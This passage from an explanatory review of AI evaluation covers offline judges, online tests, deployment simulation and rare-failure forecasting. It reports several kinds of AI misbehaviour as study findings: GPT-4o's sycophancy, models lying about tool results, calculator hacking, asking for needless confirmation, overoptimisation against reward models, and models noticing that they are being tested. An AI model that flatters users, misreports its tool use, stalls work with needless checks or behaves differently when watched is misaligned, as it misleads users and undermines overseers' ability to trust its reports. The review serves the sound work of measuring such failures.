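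Automatic judges cause another problem if they are more accurate on one version than on the other. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90 per cent of good answers and 95 per cent of bad ones. If this applies to both versions, every measured effect shrinks by 15 per cent, which does not weaken the relation. But suppose a new version raises the share of good answers from 63 to 65 per cent, and its unfamiliar style means that the judge correctly labels only 87 per cent of them. The measured share then falls by 0.25 points, although the true share rose by 2. Adding more tasks would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

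Schultzberg tried the method on 183 pairs of headlines from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected $R^2$ was only 0.02. The shipping threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule required an online test for every headline. Since clarity and clicks are different goals, the result mainly shows that the rule can detect an unsuitable evaluation, and it is weak evidence about evaluations designed to predict the outcome.

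### Offline scores and online tests at two companies

GitHub Copilot suggests edits to programmers as they type. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) compared offline scores with the results of 20 complete online tests, each of a different candidate, with ten from each of two development phases. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations between offline scores and online effects. Retained text is the number of suggested characters that users had accepted and not deleted five minutes later.

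| Offline measure | Online effect on | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests (recorded editing sessions) | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval (multi-line code completion) | Retained text | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation (ratio of acceptances to rejections) | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
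| Pseudo-Online Evaluation | Retained text | 0.10 | −0.24 |

None of the correlations was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With ten candidates, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant even without that correction, so the analysis could easily have missed a useful relation. The team had also screened candidates offline, which probably narrowed the range of scores. Still, the results give little reason to choose a candidate by these scores alone. Candidates with higher scores on the Simulation Tests tended to have more suggestions dismissed, perhaps because they made more suggestions.

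The online effect also depended on the software around the model. In one test, the final model reduced the text retained after 30 seconds by 13 per cent compared with the previous system. In another, which combined the same model with four changes to the editor, the reduction was only 3 per cent and not significant. One of those changes stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again. Dismissals rose by 12 per cent in the first test and fell by 10 per cent in the second, although neither change remains significant after correction for the 12 measures in each test. An offline score for the model alone could not have predicted both results.

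Meta had more success with an offline score fitted to past online tests. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return to the assistant within six hours, and applied it to candidate assistants' answers in 4,832 fixed conversations. A separate formula converted the difference between candidate and control into a predicted change in engagement over seven days. It used four inputs, including the classifier's score and whether the candidate model belonged to a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

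Li and colleagues fixed the formula before comparing its predictions with 113 results from eight later experiments. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A prediction counts as correct only if the online effect was significant and in the predicted direction.

| Candidate and control | Comparisons | F1, classifier alone | F1, full formula | Wrong direction, classifier / formula |
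|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 / 0 |
| Different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 / 0 |
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 / 0 |

The classifier almost always predicted the wrong direction when the models belonged to different tiers, and knowing the tiers largely corrected this. The first row is more relevant to a developer tuning a prompt or choosing between similar checkpoints. In that row, the formula's advantage was only 3.7 points, with a range of 0 to 11.1 when the researchers resampled whole experiments. The overall F1 of 81.1 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how well the formula would rank small changes.

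The formula nevertheless seems more useful than Meta's alternatives. On 157 comparisons, it reached an F1 of 72.4 per cent, while the best of five other offline evaluators reached 46.7. Li and colleagues recommend using it to decide which candidates to test first, but still rely on online tests to decide which to release.

### Calibrating a judge

If past online tests are scarce, a developer can collect the true outcome for a small sample of answers and use it to correct a cheap judge. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose the following method:

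1. Have the judge score every answer from each version of the product.
2. Obtain the expensive outcome, such as an expert's rating, for a small sample of answers from the current version.
3. Fit a function $f$ that converts the judge's score into the expected outcome. The simplest option is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. A more flexible option also takes the length of the answer into account.
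4. Use $f$ to convert the scores of all answers and compare the versions' averages. The confidence intervals include the uncertainty in $f$, which the method estimates by refitting it to many resampled datasets.
5. Audit each new version by obtaining the true outcome for another 50 to 200 answers.

The audit calculates the average error of the converted scores:

$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(Y_i - f(S_i)\right)$$

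Here $m$ is the number of audited answers. If $\bar{e}$ differs significantly from zero, the calibration does not hold for that version. The developer then has to recalibrate the judge or avoid reporting an absolute score.

In the example of the judge that rewards length, calibrating on the current version would give $f(S) = S - 1.5$, which is exact for that version. The two answers from the new version score 6 and 8, so their average predicted satisfaction is 5.5, but their true average is 4, and the audit would find an average error of −1.5. Including length in the calibration could prevent the error, but only if the sample contained answers of different lengths.

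Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Five versions of a chatbot answered every prompt. Two were identical apart from the random seed, one used a larger model, one had a different prompt, and one gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. The "true outcomes" were scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

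| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of versions in the right order | 90.9% | 94.4% (with length) |
| Typical error in a version's average, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.023 |
| 95% confidence intervals that contained the true average | 0% | About 95% |

With GPT-5 scores for 5 per cent of the answers, the method ordered 99 per cent of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of scoring everything with GPT-5. But the raw judge already ordered most pairs correctly, and four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful version. The experiment therefore supports calibration more strongly as a way to correct absolute scores than as a way to choose between similar versions.

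Three of the four other versions passed the audit. The unhelpful one failed, and the calibrated judge had overestimated its quality by 0.31, an error large enough to detect easily. If the errors on single answers had a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 100 answers would measure their average to within about 0.04, which is too imprecise to assess many product changes. Errors in opposite directions for different groups of users could also cancel in the average.

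The experiment shows only that one model's scores can predict GPT-5's, which are not user outcomes. Replacing GPT-5's scores with expert ratings would be straightforward, because experts can grade a new version's answers before release. User satisfaction is harder to use because it can't be measured until people have used the new version, so an audit against it would need at least a small online test.

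### What optimisation does to a surrogate

A surrogate that works well for ordinary changes can still fail once developers optimise for it. Suppose a system samples many answers and keeps the one that scores highest with the judge that rewards length. If quality and length are independent and normally distributed, this selection raises each in proportion to its variance. User satisfaction falls if the variance of length is more than twice that of quality. Length is usually easier to increase than quality, so strong optimisation tends to raise the score more through length, which users dislike, than through quality.

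In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect with reward models. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained others to imitate its preferences. When they optimised a language model's answers against an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising, but the original's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the original's score followed the formula

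$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the initial model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance.

Optimising for users' approval may have contributed to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in 2025, but a similar problem can arise even when the model isn't trained to optimise the surrogate. If developers keep revising a change until it passes the offline evaluation, they may learn to raise the score without helping users. A company that relies only on offline scores to decide what to release may not notice, because it no longer measures the online effects of those changes.

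Schultzberg simulated a company that used the decision rule with a 10 per cent limit. From the seventh period, each point of true eval gain beyond 2 points reduced the online effect by 0.08 points. The company shipped about 19 of 150 changes per period without an online test, and 31 per cent of these had no benefit. Continuous checks on the changes still tested online detected the problem in only 1.7 per cent of simulations, because the most affected changes usually skipped those tests.

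Random audits were far more effective. When the company ran online tests on a random 40 per cent of the changes it would otherwise have shipped on their scores alone, it detected the problem in 96 per cent of simulations, typically three or four periods after the problem began. Raising the shipping threshold would not have solved the problem, because after the relation changed, the risk of no benefit was at least 21 per cent at every eval score. The company therefore had to return to online tests.

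## Forecasting misbehaviour after release

Even an online test can miss a problem that none of its measures reflects. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

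*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that offline evaluations generally looked good before the release, and that the small group of users in the online test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

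The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The online test also used these ratings, so a model trained to earn them would probably do well whether or not it served users better. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

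OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when online tests look good. These steps should help prevent a repeat, but a test written after one failure gives little warning of a different one.

### Safety tests and rates in use

Many safety tests consist of prompts that people wrote or selected to provoke a failure. These tests can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but they reveal little about how often it will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: the tests cover only the failures that somebody anticipated, their prompts are unrepresentative of ordinary use, and models can often recognise them as tests and may then behave differently.

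OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, illustrate the second problem. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe response to 21 per cent of the harassment prompts, while in use about 63 of every 100,000 replies contained harassment. The two rates also often do not rise and fall together, which makes the test less useful for forecasting. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on prompts about non-violent wrongdoing dropped from 7.7 per cent to zero, while the rate in use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. On extremism, none of the four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed any test prompt, yet the rate in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

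### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, propose to test a new model on ordinary conversations instead. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to the chosen message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
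4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count the share of replies that show it. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, and the other nine were forms of misalignment, such as lying about the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. Language models did the grading. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly apply to ordinary chat.

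Each simulation produces only one new reply, so it cannot show how a user and a model influence each other over many messages, which could matter for a problem such as sycophancy. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues could compare deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts on nine kinds of harmful content across three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where its score stayed at zero and so gave no prediction.

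In the other 14 cases, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Developers do not know before release which rates will change substantially, so the totals across all 27 cases, 20 for simulation and 16 for Challenging Prompts, are a fairer measure of simulation's practical advantage. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, including those without a Challenging Prompts test, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the larger changes.

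The forecast rates were also close to the actual ones in most cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the Pearson correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so even a crude forecast would correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates correlate with the simulated forecasts at 0.88, and almost as strongly, at 0.87, with the actual rates of GPT-5.2.

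The table shows six of the 20 rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
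| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would become about three times as common. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Simulation forecast that the rate would fall, but it rose to 21 times the forecast level.

Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had specified a test of whether simulation was more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. If $K$ of $N$ replies show a kind of misbehaviour and the forecast rate is $p$, the forecast's score is

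$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Simulation had the lower (better) score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average was slightly worse, and the test found no overall gain ($p = 0.66$). The result depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. Leaving out the first row of the table would have given simulation the better average. Simulation did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It seems most useful for detecting large changes, while small differences between a forecast and the current rate may be simulation errors.

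The GPT-5.4 forecasts also differ from those that Williams and colleagues registered before release in March 2026. The team improved the simulation afterwards and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them examined the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. In the corrected analysis, simulation estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts ($p = 0.047$), but its advantage was not significant with the original forecasts ($p = 0.13$).

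Auditing simulated conversations for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success, detecting calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran the audit in retrospect and found that it would have revealed the behaviour before release. Calculator hacking was relatively common, so this is little evidence that the audit would catch subtler or rarer problems. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misalignment in the conversations with GPT-5.4.

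### Unrealistic simulation and changing users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people write different messages to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on those from GPT-5.2. If $r(X \to Y)$ is the rate when model $X$ replies to conversations from model $Y$, and $r(X)$ is the actual rate, then

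$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from different conversations, and the second is the error from the environment. The two can cancel, so if the older conversations halve a rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. This is encouraging because developers can fix software but cannot control what people ask. The GPT-5 models were fairly similar, so the error from changing conversations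 may not stay small for a release that gives users very different tools.

Rates of misbehaviour also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of it. Using only the latest conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

### Can models tell that it is a test?

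Simulation is also less likely to alert a model that it is under evaluation. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked it to identify which came from tests. It classified as tests 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of conventional tests, 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones. The conventional tests often contained obvious cues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

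A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it was considering how somebody might monitor or judge it. Such signs appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and in 62 to 76 per cent of test runs designed to reveal scheming or cheating. Explicit statements that it was undergoing an alignment test appeared in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of those test runs. Rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

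The language models that graded the model's reasoning also judged that these thoughts influenced its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulation. This is a stronger reason for concern than recognition alone. But this measurement, like the graders for several kinds of misalignment, depends on the model writing down its thinking. Both could miss problems if future models reason less openly.

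### Simulated tools and simulated customers

Simulation is harder for agents. A programming agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files, and those files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's programming agent.

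The simulator's responses became much more realistic when it could consult four sources: the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls, and online services with read-only access. In each trial, GPT-5.4 compared a real continuation of the work with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5 per cent when it had all four, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

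When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own earlier work, the rates of misalignment were also close to the real rates. This replay tests whether the environment is realistic, but a new model may approach a task differently and request information that the old records do not contain.

In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents they had developed for the digital bank Nubank, using language models to simulate both the customers and the responses to the agents' tool calls. For each of four agents already in use, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones, using five automatic checks. The agents' average failure scores in simulated and real conversations had a Pearson correlation of 0.74, and the simulation ranked five of the six pairs of agents in the same order as the real conversations. However, the correlation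 is not statistically significant, because with only four agents it would have to reach 0.95.

The simulated customers wrote more than real ones. Only 22 per cent of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89 per cent of real customers. Seven experts correctly identified 84 per cent of the real conversations and 70 per cent of the simulated ones.

Two agents chosen with the help of simulation nevertheless did well in online tests. With the first, the share of cases that customers completed without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the previous agent. Replacing its underlying model later added 8.8 points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. These results show that the process can find improvements, but not how many good candidates the simulation rejected, because Nubank did not test those on customers.

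The simulation also leaves out the bank's own systems. If an agent orders a replacement card, the simulator returns a plausible confirmation, but no real system processes the order. Alcobaça and colleagues therefore say that the simulation does not test the behaviour of those systems, delays, lasting changes to records or unintended side effects. An agent could pass every simulated conversation and still fail because a real system responds slowly or handles a request unexpectedly.

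### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection that volunteers provided in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new replies in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts of misbehaviour based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64 per cent of comparisons.

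*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Of the forecasts, 95 per cent were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. That is enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but a poor basis for deciding whether a new model is slightly safer than the old one. The errors were much larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools, because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools. Grading without access to the models' reasoning, as an outside researcher would usually have to, increased the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

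Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies. For 11 models, this ranking correlated at 0.97 with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misalignment. They suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also matters in extreme situations. Their more cautious explanation is that common faults such as invented facts may largely determine both rankings, in which case the agreement provides little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

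### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure happens once in ten million replies, a sample of one million has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no case, yet a billion replies after release would contain about 100. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures before any has occurred. They use the fact that a model's replies vary. A prompt that the model has refused every time may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer, and this probability shows how close the model is to failing. For each prompt in a small evaluation, they convert this probability $p$ into a score:

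$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is roughly a straight line at the highest scores:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. To forecast the level that only one prompt in $n$ will exceed, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and convert the score back into a probability:

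$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

For example, in a hypothetical evaluation, one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4.8}$. The size of the exponent falls by a fifth, from 6 to 4.8, and the straight line implies the same proportional fall with every further tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast probability is therefore $10^{-3.84}$, or about 1 in 6,900, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and about 1 in 1,200 for the riskiest in 100,000.

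Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Of the forecasts, 72 per cent were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent came within one order of magnitude.

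The direction of an error matters too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause false alarms or waste auditors' effort. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, and the normal distribution did so 72 per cent of the time.

These experiments usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have required a great many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change:

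$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version as from the original counts as a thousandth of a case. This method gave estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights.

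Such estimates can differ greatly from the result of asking once. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it produced its most likely reply to each. When 10,000 replies were randomly sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most dangerous of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer similar prompts safely.

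In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of a model, but they extrapolate from mixtures of that version and the original. They note that the straight line Jones and colleagues found may reflect how the harmfulness of prompts varies within a dataset more than how the model behaves in a given situation.

The forecast could then fail on a different set of prompts, as it did in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). They used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated this probability for all 11 models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

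Jones and colleagues explain that an evaluation may miss a rare kind of prompt that will appear after release. If one prompt in 100 million is of an unusually dangerous kind, a million test prompts will probably include none of them, while ten billion prompts in use will include about 100. The highest scores in the evaluation then come only from ordinary prompts, and extrapolating from them cannot predict the scores of the dangerous kind. This can happen even if the test prompts are a random sample of those in use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their prompts after release, as people trying to misuse a model are likely to do.

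A better formula will not help if ordinary prompts carry no information about the dangerous ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small evaluation set and a large set that represents use, and train the model so that the forecast from the small set matches the highest scores in the large one. To discourage training from making the model more predictable by making it more dangerous, they allow only changes that push a prompt's risk down. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new prompts. A gentler version of the training, used for a small model on the toxic WildChat prompts, gave a median reduction of 3.3-fold.

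## What evaluators propose: evidence of validity and rules for reporting

Researchers have proposed several ways to make test scores better evidence about results in use. Some want to run the same wide range of tests on every model. Others want benchmark authors to define what they are measuring and publish evidence that their benchmarks measure it, or want rankings to depend on how well results generalise to new situations. Regulators have to classify models before much of this evidence exists, and the European Union has chosen the amount of computation used to train a model as a very early surrogate.

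### Many tasks and several measures

Until 2022, developers mostly chose their own benchmarks, which made their models hard to compare. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) selected 16 core scenarios, each a task in a particular subject area and language. They found that the average model had previously been tested on only 17.9 per cent of them, and that some well-known models had no scenarios in common. They then tested 30 prominent models under the same conditions, which raised the average to 96 per cent.

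"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" measured accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness to changes such as typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on its core scenarios. It covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure, and added 26 scenarios on specific topics such as disinformation. The tests cost about $38,000 in fees and used about 19,500 hours of processor time.

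Liang and colleagues accept that no benchmark can cover every use. They want benchmark designers to list the uses and qualities that matter, choose which to test, and state what they have left out. Their own benchmark, HELM, covered only English.

In an early test of the link between loss and accuracy, Liang and colleagues found that bits per byte on The Pile predicted accuracy poorly across model families, although only some of the models had trained on The Pile. They called for new upstream measures that reliably predict later results, including results other than accuracy.

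They also found that testing models under identical conditions does not guarantee a fair comparison. Meta's OPT scored 79.1 per cent on HellaSwag when it judged each ending separately, but 30.2 per cent when the prompt listed all the endings. The best format differed between models, so using one format for every model favours some over others.

A year later, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a cheaper version. It dropped perplexity and calibration, mainly because many companies no longer let outsiders see their models' probabilities. It also dropped robustness and fairness, because both had correlated well with accuracy. In effect, accuracy became a surrogate for both, but a strong correlation can hide serious exceptions. In the original results, TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6 per cent, but fell to 38.9 per cent when the testers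 altered the text.

HELM Lite combines results into a mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over scenarios. A model's mean win rate therefore depends on which other models are included. Suppose model B beats model A on two of three scenarios, so B leads when only these two are compared. If two weak models are added that beat B on the third scenario but never beat A, A's mean win rate becomes 78 per cent and B's 67 per cent, so A leads. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) reports the same problem in HELM's real results, where removing a low-ranked model could change the leader.

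The Stanford group behind HELM later extended it to images, audio and medicine, among other areas. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the group stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on 1 June 2026, so readers cannot use them to compare the newest models.

### Defining what a test measures

A wide range of tests can still measure the wrong things. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the evaluation of AI to the measurement of democracy or ideology in social science. People disagree about what such concepts mean, and nobody can observe them directly. Wallach and colleagues therefore want evaluators to write an explicit definition before they build a test. They distinguish four levels, which they illustrate with a test for text that demeans social groups:

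1. The background concept includes everything that people might mean by demeaning text.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. An evaluator might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and count comparisons of these groups to animals, objects or diseases.
3. The measurement instruments are the practical means of counting, such as human annotators, their instructions and a rule for adding up the counts.
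4. The measurements are the resulting scores. An output that compares a group once to animals and once to a disease scores 2.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the important aspects of the concept. This test omits slurs, and people with disabilities might object that it also omits patronising descriptions of them as "inspirational".

Construct validity is the degree to which scores measure the intended concept. Scores from a test of demeaning text, for example, should agree with those from another sound test of demeaning text, and less closely with a measure of general hostility, because a model can be rude without demeaning a group.

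Predictive validity concerns whether a test's scores predict something outside the test. Wallach and colleagues suggest checking whether the scores predict which prompts mentioned the chosen groups, since replies to such prompts often contain demeaning text. This check can expose a faulty test, but passing it would not show that the scores forecast anything, because the prompt comes before the output. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know, for example, whether models with lower scores later receive fewer complaints.

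Wallach and colleagues find that many benchmarks test a vague concept without first defining it precisely. StereoSet and a similar benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, define stereotypes only in general terms. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. This may partly explain why one study found no correlation between StereoSet scores and stereotypes in generated text, although the study did not test this explanation.

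How much evidence a benchmark needs depends on what people claim from its results. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) makes this point with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of a set of these problems. To claim that it can solve Olympiad problems, its developer mainly has to show that the set is representative and was not in the training data. To claim that it reasons well, the developer also needs results from other subjects and evidence that the score does not merely reflect skill at mathematics tests. To claim that it will help engineers, the developer needs evidence from engineers.

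### What 445 benchmarks report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark authors provide evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed these down with keyword searches and screening by a language model. Twenty-nine experts then selected and reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

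| What the authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose questions only from readily available sources | 12.3% |
| Chose questions partly from such sources | 27.0% |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
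| Compared their results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared them with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8 per cent) concerned concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. The figure of 53.4 per cent is based on a lenient standard, since it includes authors who only suggested that their design better reflected what users want. Fewer than a third of the benchmarks had a comparison with a more realistic setting, which is the evidence closest to a test of predictive validity.

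The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement after correction for chance was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, so it may not describe the tests developers now use most.

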